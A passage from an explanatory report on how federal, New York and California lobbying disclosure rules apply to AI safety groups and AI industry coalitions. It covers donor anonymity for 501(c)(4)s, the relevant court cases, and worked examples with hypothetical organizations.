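| Investor living in London, not a US citizen | Gives $200,000 a year for Northgate's general budget and has no part in the lobbying | Yes | The investor finances about 32 percent of Northgate's activities, and the foreign-entity rule covers individuals |

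Whether Northgate must name the foundation with a committee seat depends on how Northgate treats a general grant and on the size of the committee. If Northgate counts only money given specifically for lobbying, the foundation has contributed nothing toward the lobbying and doesn't have to be named, even though its officer helps make the decisions. One seat in eight is 12.5 percent of the votes, which should leave the website exception available. On a committee of five, the same officer would have 20 percent, and Northgate would probably have to name the foundation on the form. The guidance has no method for measuring control, so counting votes is only one way to do it.

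The AI company's situation closely resembles an example in the guidance, in which ten organizations each contribute $50,000 to a coalition and a vice president of one of them helps direct the coalition's lobbying. The coalition must disclose the vice president's organization. A member that paid the same $50,000 but stayed out of the strategy group could remain unnamed. If all ten have an equal say and the coalition lists them on its website, the registration might give the web address instead of their names.

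The form would probably not show the London investor's full $200,000, because it covers only the contribution to lobbying. At Northgate's usual 14 percent, that would be about $27,000 a year. An investor would probably not be named on the form if they gave only $30,000 a year, which would finance about 5 percent of Northgate's activities, or if they gave the full amount but lived in Chicago.

The domestic rule reveals more about industry coalitions than about safety groups that rely on individual donors, because coalition members are mostly companies. This difference doesn't apply to companies that only give money and take no part in the lobbying.

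### What the filings list

Filings for four AI safety groups, covering parts of 2025, list no affiliated organizations or foreign entities. The most informative is the registration that Neil Hill Global Strategies filed for ARI, effective November 19, 2025. Its web address field is blank, which suggests the firm was not using the website exception. The firm's position must be that no organization met both parts of the test.

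This is consistent with what ARI and its funders have published. Open Philanthropy's $3 million grant would not require it to be listed on the form unless it also helped direct the firm's lobbying. Outsiders cannot check whether any funder did, because groups do not have to publish minutes of their strategy meetings.

The other three filings are quarterly reports. Encode AI Corporation (2025) reported $50,000 in lobbying expenses for the second quarter of 2025 and listed no affiliated or foreign entities, although Encode names seven institutional funders on its website. In the fourth-quarter reports for The Alliance for Secure AI Action and the American Security Fund, the lines for adding such entities are blank. Quarterly reports are weaker evidence than registrations because filers use them to report changes. A blank line shows that the filer added no entity that quarter, but an earlier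 filing could still list one.

Lobbying records show some foreign connections even without the foreign-entity rule. A US Senate record lists the United Kingdom as the country of Control AI, an advocacy group that became a client of a Virginia lobbying firm in February 2024. A US corporation, Control AI US, Inc., became a client in July 2025. If a British organization provides a major part of the corporation's money, the corporation's registration must name that organization, even if Americans make all the lobbying decisions.

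The law firm DLA Piper (2025) registered to lobby for NODA AI, a defense company in Texas, and listed no affiliated or foreign entities. The blank fields leave less undisclosed than they might for an advocacy group, because the company is itself the client. They also indicate that no foreign investor owns 20 percent or more of the company.

Coalitions are a better test of the rule. The AI Infrastructure Coalition started in November 2025 to support President Trump's AI Action Plan and oppose closer scrutiny of the industry. Axios' *AI Infrastructure Coalition launches to push pro-AI policies* (2025) names 15 of its members, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Andreessen Horowitz and ExxonMobil. The list doesn't show which members pay for lobbying or decide what to ask for. If the coalition hires lobbyists, its registration should identify the members that do both. If 15 or more members shared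 control evenly, each would have less than 7 percent, so the coalition could meet the requirement by linking to a membership page.

Members' reports can include payments to a coalition, but they don't show which coalition received the money. A company that files lobbying reports must ask each association it belongs to how much of its dues goes to lobbying, and include that amount in its own expenses. Adding a coalition's lobbying total to its members' totals may therefore count the same money twice.

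## Why donors to a 501(c)(4) can stay anonymous

Federal lobbying reports rarely name a group's donors, and tax law keeps donors' names off the public copy of a 501(c)(4)'s tax return. Since 2020, the group has not had to send those names to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) each year either. Congress could change both tax rules. The First Amendment limits how much disclosure it could require, but courts have accepted disclosure tied to lobbying more readily than general demands for donor lists.

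### What the tax code requires

Section 6033 of the Internal Revenue Code requires most tax-exempt organizations to file an annual return, usually Form 990. Groups that normally take in $50,000 a year or less can send a short electronic notice instead. Under the section, a 501(c)(3) must include the names and addresses of its large contributors in its return. The section does not require this of a 501(c)(4), so the Treasury Department can decide by regulation whether those groups must name their contributors.

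Tax returns are normally confidential, but Section 6104 requires the IRS to make exempt organizations' returns public and requires the organizations to give copies to people who ask. However, the IRS may not publish contributors' names and addresses, and organizations can remove them from the copies they hand out. Private foundations and political organizations, such as PACs, do not get this protection.

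Because the two sections work separately, a change in what the IRS receives does not have to change what the public can read.

### What goes on Schedule B

Under the IRS's *Instructions for Schedule B (Form 990)* (2024), a group generally lists every contributor, including companies, foundations and other exempt organizations, that gave it $5,000 or more in money or property during the tax year. The group can ignore separate gifts of less than $1,000 when it adds up what each contributor gave, so someone who sends $900 every month may not have to be listed.

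Many charities have a higher threshold. If a charity gets at least a third of its support from the public, it lists only donors who gave at least $5,000 and more than 2 percent of its total contributions. In the IRS's example, a charity that raised $700,000 has a threshold of $14,000 and leaves out a donor who gave $11,000. By the same formula, a charity that raised $10 million would not have to report a $150,000 gift to the IRS.

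A 501(c)(4) also fills in Schedule B, but it writes "N/A" where the donor's name and address would go. It must keep the names in its records and give them to the IRS on request.

| Type of organization | Does it name large donors to the IRS? | Does the public copy name them? |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Yes | No |
| 501(c)(3) private foundation | Yes | Yes |
| 501(c)(4) | Only if the IRS asks | No |
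| Political organization that files Form 990 | Generally yes | Yes |

Charities get tax advantages, but only private foundations have to publish their donors. These foundations typically get their money from one family or company.

The public copy of Schedule B still shows the amount of each large contribution, unless the amount would clearly identify the donor. Lakeside's return should therefore list a $100,000 gift, with "N/A" in place of the retired engineer's name. These amounts help readers judge how much a group depends on one donor. Of two groups that each raised $2 million, for example, one might have received $1.8 million from a single contributor, while the other's largest gift was $60,000.

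### The 2020 regulation

Until 2018, Treasury regulations required a 501(c)(4) to name its large donors on the Schedule B it filed with the IRS. The IRS dropped the requirement that year without inviting public comment. Steve Bullock, then governor of Montana, challenged the change, and in July 2019 a federal court set it aside on procedural grounds. The court did not rule on whether the IRS needed the names.

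The Treasury and the IRS then proposed the same change as a formal regulation. They received 8,387 comments, held a hearing and issued the final version on May 28, 2020. The IRS's *Guidance Under Section 6033 Regarding the Reporting Requirements of Exempt Organizations* (2020) gives the main arguments for and against the change.

Opponents argued that donors' names help the IRS catch groups that serve their backers' private interests or do too much election work. They also feared that asking for names during an audit would alert a group and give it a chance to hide evidence. The IRS replied that an audit begins with a letter, so the group already knows about it before the IRS asks for names. It also said it used the names mainly during audits and did not need them to decide which groups to audit.

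The IRS also had a practical reason to stop collecting donors' names. It had accidentally released confidential information from returns in the past, and if it didn't have the names, it couldn't release them by mistake. Groups would also no longer have to report the names and then remove them from public copies.

Many opponents of the regulation were more worried about elections, including the risk of secret foreign money. But the public could not see donors' names before 2018 either, so the regulation does not explain why journalists cannot find a 501(c)(4)'s donors. It may have made some investigations harder. Federal law enforcement can obtain tax information for non-tax criminal cases under certain conditions, such as a court order, but a 501(c)(4)'s return no longer contains the names, so investigators have to get them from the group or another source.

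### Privacy for members and donors

The First Amendment protects people's right to join together to promote a cause. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court held that forcing a group to reveal its members can violate that right. *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), a later Supreme Court case about donors, describes the background to the Alabama case. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, had opened an office in Alabama and supported racial integration in universities and public transportation. Its members faced threats of violence and economic reprisals. The state's attorney general demanded its membership lists as part of an effort to drive the organization out of Alabama.

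The Supreme Court ruled that the NAACP could keep its membership lists private because disclosure would endanger members, and Alabama had no interest strong enough to justify deterring people from joining. The ruling depended on those facts and did not give every group a right to secrecy. Judges have since disagreed about how much evidence of danger a group needs.

### "Who is putting up the money"

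Four years earlier, in *United States v. Harriss* (1954), the Court had upheld the Federal Regulation of Lobbying Act of 1946, which required registered lobbyists to report every quarter each person who had given $500 or more toward their lobbying. Before upholding the law, the Court narrowed it to meet a complaint that it was too vague.

The Court reasoned that members of Congress cannot personally investigate every pressure on them, and that without help they may mistake a special interest for a champion of the public good. Congress only wanted to know "who is being hired, who is putting up the money, and how much", and had not banned any lobbying.

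The 1946 law's disclosure rules covered individual contributors. When Congress replaced it with the Lobbying Disclosure Act in 1995, it wrote broader rules for lobbyists but required them to name only certain organizations among their funders. Northgate's $400,000 donor can stay out of its lobbying filings because Congress chose not to require the name. The Supreme Court has never ruled that lobbying law must protect such donors' anonymity.

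In *National Association of Manufacturers v. Taylor* (2009), the D.C. Circuit applied *Harriss* to the current rule on affiliated organizations. The National Association of Manufacturers (NAM) had more than 11,000 corporate members and kept its membership list confidential. Hundreds of its members paid enough to meet the rule's money threshold. NAM did not have to name any of them before the 2007 change, and it argued that publicity would now discourage companies from taking part.

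The court, which hears federal appeals in Washington, agreed that disclosure can burden free speech and association. But it upheld the rule under strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test, which required the government to show that the rule effectively advanced a compelling interest and was narrowly tailored to it.

NAM argued that Congress had meant to expose only "stealth coalitions", temporary alliances whose names hide their members. The court pointed out that the law covers "any organization" that meets its tests, and that the word "manufacturers" in NAM's name reveals little about which of 11,000 companies want a particular bill. NAM also demanded studies or statistics to show why the rule was necessary. The court answered that favoring openness in government is a value judgment, which Congress can make without data.

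NAM also objected that the rule leaves out individuals. The court declined to strike the rule down on that ground because Congress can deal with a problem one step at a time. The case did not test a law requiring disclosure of passive donors.

### California's demand for donor lists

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Bonta*, which concerned charities rather than lobbying groups. California's attorney general required charities that raised money in the state to submit their full Schedule B, including donors' names. About 60,000 charities renewed their registrations each year, and nearly all had to send the form. The attorney general's office was supposed to keep the names confidential and said it needed them to investigate fraud.

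Two conservative nonprofits, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation and the Thomas More Law Center, refused to disclose their donors to California. They showed that they and their supporters had faced bomb threats, stalking and physical violence. California's promise of confidentiality also looked weak, because the foundation found nearly 2,000 confidential Schedule Bs on the attorney general's public website. An expert witness found that changing one digit in a web address opened hundreds of thousands of other confidential documents.

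The most damaging finding to California's case was that the state made little use of the forms. The trial judge could not find "a single, concrete instance" in which collecting a Schedule B before an investigation had helped the state.

Six justices ruled for the two nonprofits, and five of them struck down the requirement for every charity in the state. Chief Justice John Roberts accepted that California had an important interest in preventing fraud, but objected that the state was collecting sensitive information from tens of thousands of charities when it would investigate only a few. In those cases, it could send a subpoena or an audit letter.

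Roberts applied a test called exacting scrutiny, which requires a disclosure rule to have a substantial relation to an important government interest. That interest must be strong enough to justify the burden on donors. The Court added that the rule must be narrowly tailored, though it need not be the least restrictive option. Only three justices said this test applies to all compelled disclosure. Justice Clarence Thomas preferred strict scrutiny, while Justices Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch left the question open.

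Justice Sonia Sotomayor and two colleagues dissented, arguing that earlier cases had required evidence that disclosure would probably lead to threats, harassment or reprisals. The two nonprofits had evidence of what might happen if their donors' names became public, but not if only the attorney general's office had them. Nobody had shown that donors to most other charities faced any danger. Sotomayor warned that organizations could now challenge all kinds of disclosure laws with vague claims about privacy.

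### Why lobbying rules do better in court

A law can publish the names of NAM's members while California cannot collect donors' names even in confidence, mainly because the two governments wanted the names for different purposes. A lobbying rule exists to tell legislators and the public who is behind a campaign, so a subpoena used only in suspicious cases would not be a substitute for publishing the names. California wanted names in case it later had to investigate a charity, and it had other ways to get them when that happened.

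The lobbying rule also covers far fewer people than Schedule B, which covers large donors to food banks and public broadcasters as well as to political causes. The lobbying rule applies only if a group's lobbying passes several thresholds and the funder both pays for that lobbying and helps direct it.

The rule that NAM challenged would probably survive today, because the appeals court had already applied a stricter test than the one Roberts used in *Bonta*. A law requiring every 501(c)(4) that lobbies to disclose all its large donors would be more likely to be struck down, because some of those donors pay for research or public education and may not care about the group's lobbying. A law limited to money spent on lobbying would be easier to defend under *Harriss*.

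The Supreme Court strengthened donor privacy again in April 2026. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court rules for First Choice in landmark donor privacy decision* (2026) describes the dispute between New Jersey and First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious nonprofit that counsels pregnant women. The state's attorney general had subpoenaed the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of donors, except those who gave through one web page. According to Religion Clause's *Pregnancy Resource Center Has Standing to Challenge Subpoena for Donor Records* (2026), the state wanted to ask some donors whether they had wrongly believed the center provided abortions.

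Lower federal courts dismissed First Choice's lawsuit because no state court had yet ordered the group to comply with the demand for its donors' names. The Supreme Court unanimously held that such a demand can do harm as soon as it arrives, so the group could sue immediately. Mother Jones' *Supreme Court Just Made It Harder to Investigate Anti-Abortion Crisis Pregnancy Centers* (2026) quotes Justice Gorsuch as writing that these demands can deter donors even if only officials will see the names.

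The U.S. Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) was about when a group can go to federal court. It sent the case back to the appeals court without settling whether New Jersey could have the donors' names. An AI safety group could rely on the ruling if a state attorney general demanded its donor list, but the ruling does not directly cover demands from a private company in a lawsuit, such as OpenAI's subpoenas to AI nonprofits.

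### The case for naming donors

Few people can judge a technical AI bill entirely on their own. A senator may hear from one group that mandatory audits would ruin small developers and from another that they would prevent a disaster. Knowing who pays each group helps the senator decide how much to trust it. A chip maker that funds a group opposing export controls has an obvious financial motive. An AI company that funds a campaign for safety rules may have one too, if the rules would cost its smaller rivals more than they cost the company.

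Donors' names can also expose front groups. During the debate on the 2007 lobbying reforms, Senator Joseph Lieberman complained about coalitions whose innocent-sounding names didn't reveal the issues they lobbied on. The lobbying report of a group called "Citizens for Responsible AI" could look the same whether the group had 10,000 members or a single corporate donor. In September 2026, Campaign Legal Center called for stronger transparency rules to make AI industry money easier to trace. It argued that a few companies and investors were drowning out the public in the AI policy debate.

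Defenders of privacy reply that a donor's name can mislead people. A foundation may support a group because it already agrees with the group, without influencing its work. A self-interested donor can pay for a sound argument. Once the name is public, opponents can attack the donor and ignore the bill. The Washington Examiner's article on Encode and the Secure AI Project, for example, put their links to the Left in its headline. A Republican legislator might find that useful context, or might reject the groups' bill without reading it.

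This reply is most convincing for donors who have no say in what a group does. It is much less convincing when a company pays a seemingly independent group to repeat the company's position, because the group's influence then depends on people not knowing about the money.

### The case for privacy

Donors have some reason to fear retaliation. Smith's article *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* describes how, in 2008, a group called Accountable America took names from campaign finance reports and wrote to nearly 10,000 conservative donors. It threatened to publicize their names and look into their lives if they continued to give. The campaign is good evidence that activists use public records to frighten donors, although the letters alone do not show how many people stopped giving.

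Donors to AI safety groups may have more ordinary worries. Encode says employees of all the frontier AI companies have given it money. An engineer who donates to a group supporting a law their employer opposes might fear losing their job or their next promotion. If Encode were legally required to publish its donors' names, some of these employees would probably stop giving.

Groups with very different politics share these concerns. Hundreds of organizations supported the two nonprofits in *Bonta*, including the American Civil Liberties Union and a group that defended California's ban on same-sex marriage. There is less evidence about how many gifts disclosure prevents. The *Bonta* majority did not need an estimate because it treated the risk of deterring donors as sufficient.

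Supporters of disclosure answer that the law can protect people in danger without hiding everyone else. They can point to *Buckley v. Valeo*, a 1976 campaign finance case in which the Supreme Court upheld disclosure of political donors but said a group could seek an exemption if it showed a reasonable probability of threats, harassment or reprisals. A billionaire who expects hostile newspaper articles is in less danger than an NAACP member was in Alabama in the 1950s.

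Exemptions only partly solve the problem. Donors have to decide whether to give before they know whether the group will get an exemption, and a cautious donor may decline. Collecting evidence of threats also takes time and money, so it is harder for a group with five employees than for a national organization.

Anonymity also protects companies, which are much less vulnerable than individuals. A company whose gift becomes public may lose customers or annoy officials, but an individual donor could be fired or followed home. A law could therefore treat companies and individuals differently, as the federal affiliated-organization rule already does.

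### New York's alternative

New York requires some groups that lobby the state to name the donors who fund that lobbying. Under the law in the New York State Senate's *Bi-monthly reports of certain lobbyists* (2022), a group that lobbies on its own behalf must disclose its funding sources if it both spent more than $15,000 on lobbying in the calendar year or the previous 12 months and devoted at least 3 percent of its total spending to lobbying in New York.

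The group must then name each source that gave more than $2,500 used for the lobbying, and state the amount. A parallel provision covers groups that hire outside lobbyists. A 2016 law lowered the spending threshold from $50,000 and the contribution threshold from $5,000, according to New York State's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*. Clients list the names in a report they file twice a year, under the New York Commission on Ethics and Lobbying in Government's *Contribution Reporting Requirements*.

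The rule covers individuals whether or not they help direct the lobbying. Suppose Northgate spends $620,000 a year and starts to lobby in Albany, the state capital. If it spends $17,000 there, it exceeds the $15,000 threshold, but the lobbying is only 2.7 percent of its budget, so it does not have to name anyone. If it spends $20,000, or 3.2 percent, it must name its $400,000 donor if more than $2,500 of that gift paid for the lobbying.

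The 3 percent condition favors large organizations. A national group with a budget of $10 million could spend $299,000 on lobbying in New York without naming any donors.

Several exemptions narrow the rule further:

- **Membership dues.** A group does not have to disclose money that members pay as dues, fees or assessments.
- **Charities.** A registered 501(c)(3) does not have to name its donors. If it gives a 501(c)(4) staff time, office space or other support worth more than $2,500, the 501(c)(4) must disclose that support.
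- **Sensitive causes.** The state ethics commission can exempt 501(c)(4)s that work mainly in areas where disclosure is likely to lead to harm or harassment. The law gives civil rights and civil liberties as examples.
- **Donors at risk.** A group can ask the commission to let it withhold particular names if disclosure may lead to harm, threats, harassment or reprisals.

The exemption for dues helps trade associations more than groups funded by donations. If AI companies fund an association's lobbying through their dues, the association does not have to disclose those payments. A safety group that funds the same amount of lobbying with gifts has to name its larger donors. The federal rule on affiliated organizations tends to help donation-funded groups more.

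If the commission refuses to protect a donor, the group can appeal to an independent hearing officer and does not have to disclose the name while the appeal is pending. State and Federal Communications' *Decision of NY's JCOPE to Deny Donor Disclosure Exemption Reversed on Appeal* (2014) reported that one such appeal had overturned a refusal by JCOPE, which enforced the rule at the time.

New York went further in 2016 with a law requiring some charities to name their donors if the charities supported a 501(c)(4) that lobbied. It also required 501(c)(4)s to name their donors if the groups spent more than $10,000 on certain public communications about policy. A federal judge struck down both provisions in *Citizens Union of the City of New York v. Attorney General of New York* (2019). The case did not concern the older rule on disclosing who funds a group's lobbying, which remains in the law.

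Under that rule, Encode, an AI safety group that claims some credit for New York's RAISE Act, would have to report its funding sources if its lobbying in New York met both conditions and no exemption applied. Encode's website already names funders, but the report would also show how much they gave and might name individuals.

### Proposals in Congress

The DISCLOSE Act, the best-known federal proposal to widen donor disclosure, has not become law. Recent versions would require groups that spend at least $10,000 on elections to name donors who gave them $10,000 or more. The House passed an early version in 2010, but Senate Republicans blocked it. In September 2022, a later version got 49 of the 60 votes it needed to advance in the Senate.

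The act would require more public disclosure from 501(c)(4)s that spend on elections or pass money to super PACs, as Public First Action has done. It would not require Lakeside or Northgate to name their donors, because both groups only lobby.

Congress would have to change a different law to identify their donors. Reversing the 2020 regulation would only send the names to the IRS, and section 6104 would still keep them from the public. If Congress extended the affiliated-organization rule to individuals, Northgate would have to name the donor who chooses its bills and lobbyists, but Lakeside could still leave out the engineer, who took no part in the lobbying. A federal version of New York's rule could cover both donors, but it would also have to cover dues if Congress wanted to treat industry associations the same way.

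## What California requires of groups that lobby the state

California's lobbying reports give much more detail than federal ones about how a group spends its money, but little more about its donors. Both the lobbying firm and its client file reports, which cover advertising aimed at voters and name the larger payees. A nonprofit that lobbies the state does not have to say who funds it, although a donor who pays specifically for lobbying may have to file a separate report.

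The rules come from the Political Reform Act, which California voters adopted in 1974. The Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC) interprets and enforces the Act, and the Secretary of State receives the filings. The Act covers attempts to influence state decisions but not lobbying of federal, city or county governments, according to the FPPC's *Lobbying Rules*. *Shaping the Future* (2012), Alliance for Justice's guide for nonprofits, explains that the Act sets no limit on lobbying and treats charities, 501(c)(4)s and companies alike.

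### Who has to file

Whether someone is a lobbyist in California depends on "direct communication" with state officials about legislation or regulations. Under the FPPC's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), this includes meetings, calls, letters and answers to officials' questions. It also includes testimony to a legislative committee, whereas testimony to Congress is not a lobbying contact under federal law. Direct communication does not include testimony on the public record of a state agency's hearing.

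The rules cover legislators and their staff, the governor and other elected state officials, the heads and board members of state agencies, and agency staff who make direct recommendations to those heads and boards. These include some career staff, most of whom the federal Lobbying Disclosure Act (LDA) does not cover.

| Filer | Trigger | Quarterly report |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbyist (employee) | Spends at least one-third of paid time in a calendar month on direct communication | Form 615, attached to the employer's report |
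| Lobbyist (contractor) | Earns $2,000 or more in a calendar month for direct communication | Form 615, attached to the firm's report |
| Lobbying firm | Is paid to lobby for others and has a lobbyist, or receives at least $5,000 in a quarter for lobbying and has anyone who communicates directly with officials for a client | Form 625 |
| Lobbyist employer | Employs a lobbyist or hires a lobbying firm | Form 635 |
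| Lobbying coalition | Ten or more persons, grouped mainly to influence state action, share the cost of a lobbyist or firm | Form 635, with a list of members |
| $5,000 filer | Has no lobbyist or firm but spends $5,000 or more in a quarter to influence state action | Form 645 |

Lobbyists give their reports to their employer or firm within two weeks after the quarter ends. Everyone else files with the Secretary of State by April 30, July 31, October 31 and January 31. Registered filers must report every quarter, even if they had no activity, but a $5,000 filer reports only for quarters in which it spends at least that much.

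Under California's one-third threshold, an employee who works 174 hours a month becomes a lobbyist at 58 hours of lobbying. The federal threshold is lower, at 20 percent of a person's time, and it includes research and planning for the lobbying. California also doesn't count the time of an employee who comes along with a registered lobbyist from the same organization to speak as an expert on a bill. Engineers at an AI company and scientists at a safety group can both use this exception.

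A contractor reaches the threshold much sooner. The $2,000 can come from several clients, so a consultant who earns $1,500 from a company and $700 from a trade association in the same month is a lobbyist. If a client pays at least $2,000 in a month for a mix of services that includes direct communication, the FPPC can presume the whole payment was for direct communication unless the consultant has evidence otherwise. The threshold has not risen with inflation, and the FPPC's *Second Quarter Update 2026* (2026) still gives it as $2,000.

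A group that hires a lobbying firm becomes a lobbyist employer however little it pays, whereas under the LDA a group that only hires a firm files nothing. California has both the client and the firm report the payments, so readers can check one report against the other. The firm must also add the client to its registration before lobbying for it, while federal law allows 45 days.

As an exception, a firm that lobbies for a client without pay can leave that client off its registration, according to the FPPC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). A group that pays a firm only to monitor or draft legislation is not a lobbyist employer. But if the group asks the firm to lobby on substantially the same matter within a year, both must report the earlier payments. A safety group could therefore pay a firm to draft an AI bill in the autumn without reporting the payment, but the payment would become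 public if the firm began lobbying for the bill in the spring.

The $5,000 rule covers groups that have no lobbyists. They must add up what they spend on direct communication, on urging other people to contact officials, and on payments to coalitions. Staff pay counts if an employee spends at least 10 percent of their time in a calendar month on this work. Travel expenses count however little time the employee spends on it. One chapter of the manual counts meals and gifts for officials toward the $5,000 under some conditions, but another leaves them out.

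Northgate, the hypothetical five-person group that did not have to register under the LDA, would have to file in California if it did the same work there. None of its staff would be a lobbyist, but its executive director, policy director and researcher each spend at least 10 percent of their time on lobbying, and that time costs about $19,000 a quarter in total. The communications manager's text messages to voters would also count, though they don't under the LDA.

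A group with many part-time advocates can still keep staff costs out of its reports. If ten employees each earn $10,000 a month and spend 9 percent of their time on lobbying, the group does not have to report the $27,000 a quarter it pays them for that work.

### What the reports show

California reports give exact amounts, while federal reports round to the nearest $10,000. California reports also separate payments to in-house lobbyists, payments to lobbying firms, hospitality and gifts for officials, and "other payments to influence", which contains most of the information that federal reports lack.

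According to the FPPC's fact sheet *Lobbying* (2016), this category includes support for lobbyists, the cost of urging others to contact officials, and any other expense the group would not have had without its lobbying. A nonprofit or company must name each person or business to which it paid $2,500 or more during the quarter, and give the address, the amount and a code for the payment's main purpose. The codes cover advertising, research, public affairs, consultants, lobbying events and staff salaries, among others. The group reports smaller payments and office overhead in a lump sum.

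An AI company would have to report the cost of a television campaign against a safety bill, and name the advertising firm, if the campaign urged viewers to contact officials. The same rule would cover a poll and mass text messages like those Encode used in Utah. In California, a group that spent at least $2,500 on each would report the poll as research and the messages as advertising.

The codes don't always show everything a payment covered. In one of the FPPC's examples, an employer pays a firm $100,000 for commercials, including $10,000 for strategy and advocacy advice. The report lists the full $100,000 as advertising because that was the payment's main purpose.

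A lobbyist employer's report can also name staff who are not lobbyists. A sample form in the FPPC's manual lists an employee with a salary payment of $2,500. Northgate's report would probably name all three staff members whose time counts. In 2026 the FPPC advised that a lobbyist employer must report what it pays people to influence state action, including people who do not qualify as lobbyists.

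Another advice letter that year concerned an expert panel the State Water Board had set up. Panel members did not count as officials in deciding who is a lobbyist. But if an organization pays an employee to influence the panel's recommendations to the board, that pay counts as lobbying spending. The same reasoning would apply if a safety group or AI company paid staff to lobby an expert panel advising a state agency on AI rules.

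California's reports also name individual officials who accept hospitality or gifts. The filer lists the date, the restaurant or other payee, and the value of what the official received. Filers make no such entry for a meeting at which nobody pays for anything. The manual's sample includes a $23.19 breakfast for a senator and the salary an association paid to the husband of a state agency's lawyer.

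Filers also report campaign contributions of $100 or more to state candidates and officeholders, unless a campaign report already lists them. Lobbyists face tighter limits than their employers and may not contribute to the campaigns of officials they are registered to lobby, or give an official more than $10 in gifts in a month.

Filers list bills by number, such as "AB 12, AB 58, AB 268", or describe them briefly. For regulations, they name the agency. Like the federal forms, California's have no place to state a position. They also do not show how much money went to each bill. A federal report is slightly more helpful because it should describe the issue as well as give the bill number.

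A filer lists only bills that it "actively lobbied", not those it merely monitored. A bill counts if the filer's staff or lobbying firm communicated directly with officials about it, or if the filer told them to. Read literally, this definition could also leave out a bill that a $5,000 filer supported only through advertising. Alliance for Justice quotes a statement some foundations put on their forms, that they lobbied on no specific bills but paid for advertising and civic engagement on health care reform. The public could see the spending but would have to look at the advertisements to find out what the foundations wanted.

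### Coalitions and trade associations

California requires coalitions to disclose their funders more fully than federal law does. Under the FPPC's *Reports by Lobbying Coalitions Which Are Lobbyist Employers* (2026), a proposed update of an existing regulation, a coalition must report every member's name, what the member paid that quarter, and the member's total since the two-year legislative session began. It must list members even if they paid only $500, paid nothing that quarter, or had no role in choosing the strategy. The coalition cannot link to a membership page instead, and individual members are not exempt.

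Members may also have to report their payments to the coalition. A member that already files lobbying reports must include these payments. A member with no lobbyist must file if it spends $5,000 or more in a quarter, including its coalition payments. In an example from the FPPC, 15 gravel companies each pay $1,200 a month, or $3,600 a quarter. None has to file separately, but the coalition's report lists all 15.

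The definition requires at least ten members, but a smaller group cannot avoid disclosure. If eight AI companies share the cost of a lobbying firm, each is a lobbyist employer and must file its own quarterly reports. Readers can see who is paying, though they have to piece together who is in the group from eight separate filings.

The larger disclosure gap is for established associations. FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code* does not treat a genuine trade, labor or membership organization as a lobbying coalition if it is ongoing and offers its members services other than lobbying. It files as an ordinary lobbyist employer and does not list its members. Paying regular dues does not make members lobbyist employers or $5,000 filers, even if the association spends part of the money on lobbying.

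Suppose 15 AI companies want to defeat a California safety bill. If they form a new group to do so and hire a lobbyist, the public can see what each company pays. If they already belong to an association that also runs conferences and training, their dues can fund the same campaign without the companies being named. But if the association charges each member an extra $6,000 for the campaign, every member that pays must file as a $5,000 filer.

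The rule can also cover safety groups. If 12 nonprofits set up a joint campaign and split a lobbying firm's bill, they would have to list all 12 contributions, but the report would not show who funds each nonprofit. A single 501(c)(4) with 12 donors would not normally be a coalition, because its donors are not members sharing the cost of a lobbyist.

### When a donor has to file

A nonprofit's own report covers its spending but not its funding. The report does not have to name a donor, even one who provides the nonprofit's whole budget, though the donor may qualify as a $5,000 filer.

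The FPPC counts payments to an organization "for the purpose of hiring a lobbyist" toward the $5,000 filing threshold, but not regular dues. A donor who gives a safety group $50,000 to hire a Sacramento lobbying firm must therefore file a report naming the group as the payee. The rule applies to individuals as well as organizations, so California can require a report from a donor whose name would not be disclosed under the LDA.

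Gifts for a group's general budget are harder to classify. In its 2012 guide, Alliance for Justice said the FPPC had not explained how the rule applies to foundations, so many lawyers relied on a letter the agency had written to a trade association. According to the letter, a funder should count a general grant if it is aware the recipient will use the money for lobbying. The FPPC had not said how much a funder must know. Alliance for Justice thought knowing a group had lobbied in the past should not be enough.

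Grants for particular projects raise a similar problem. Most of the lawyers Alliance for Justice surveyed believed a project's only funder should count its grant if the project includes lobbying, but they had no clear guidance on how much of it to count. If several funders share the cost, each has a better argument that it is not paying for the lobbying.

| How the donor gives | Does the donor have to file? |
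|---|---|
| $400,000 for the general budget, without knowing how the group will use it | Probably not |
| The same gift, knowing that a large part will pay for lobbying in Sacramento | Probably, if the FPPC applies the reasoning in its letter |
| $100,000 as the only funder of a project that includes lobbying | Probably, according to most of the lawyers surveyed |
| $50,000 to hire a lobbying firm | Yes |
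| Regular dues to an established trade association | No |

A funder can often avoid filing by limiting its grant to the part of a project's budget that isn't for lobbying. Alliance for Justice describes a $100,000 project with $80,000 for public education and $20,000 for lobbying. A foundation that reads the budget and gives $80,000 should not have to count the grant, because the group can pay for the lobbying with other money, though the grant still makes the lobbying easier to afford.

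Northgate's $400,000 donor chooses its bills and lobbyists, so that donor would find it hard to claim ignorance. If Northgate ran the same operation in California, the donor would probably have to file.

A donor who pays the group's lobbying firm directly is easier to find. The firm must report both the client and the source of the payment, so the donor's name appears even if the donor files nothing.

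In other cases, disclosure depends on donors knowing about a little-known rule. The nonprofit's report does not show when a donor's report is missing. The uncertainty about general grants also makes it hard to tell whether a donor who does not file has broken the law.

### A group that sponsors an AI bill

Mariposa AI Action is a hypothetical 501(c)(4) that sponsors a California bill requiring outside audits of AI models. A sponsor here is an outside group that proposes a bill to a legislator and helps get it passed. Mariposa has one half-time advocate, who works 80 hours a month and earns $14,400 a quarter. The advocate spends 20 of those hours each month meeting legislators and preparing for those meetings. Mariposa also hires a lobbying firm and pays for online advertisements asking voters to call their state senators.

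The table shows Mariposa's lobbying costs from April to June. The last column shows what federal reports would contain if Mariposa ran the same campaign for a bill in Congress.

| Item | Cost | California reports | Federal reports on a similar campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying firm | $24,000 | Mariposa and the firm both report the payment | The firm reports $20,000; Mariposa includes the cost in its total |
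| Advocate's lobbying time | $3,600 | Mariposa names the advocate and gives the amount | Mariposa names the advocate as a lobbyist and includes the cost in its total |
| Advertising agency | $60,000 | Mariposa names the agency and gives the amount | Nothing |
| Printer, for flyers to voters | $1,800 | Part of a lump sum | Nothing |
| Overhead for the lobbying | $900 | Part of a lump sum | Part of Mariposa's total |
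| **Mariposa's total** | **$90,300** | **$90,300** | **$30,000** |

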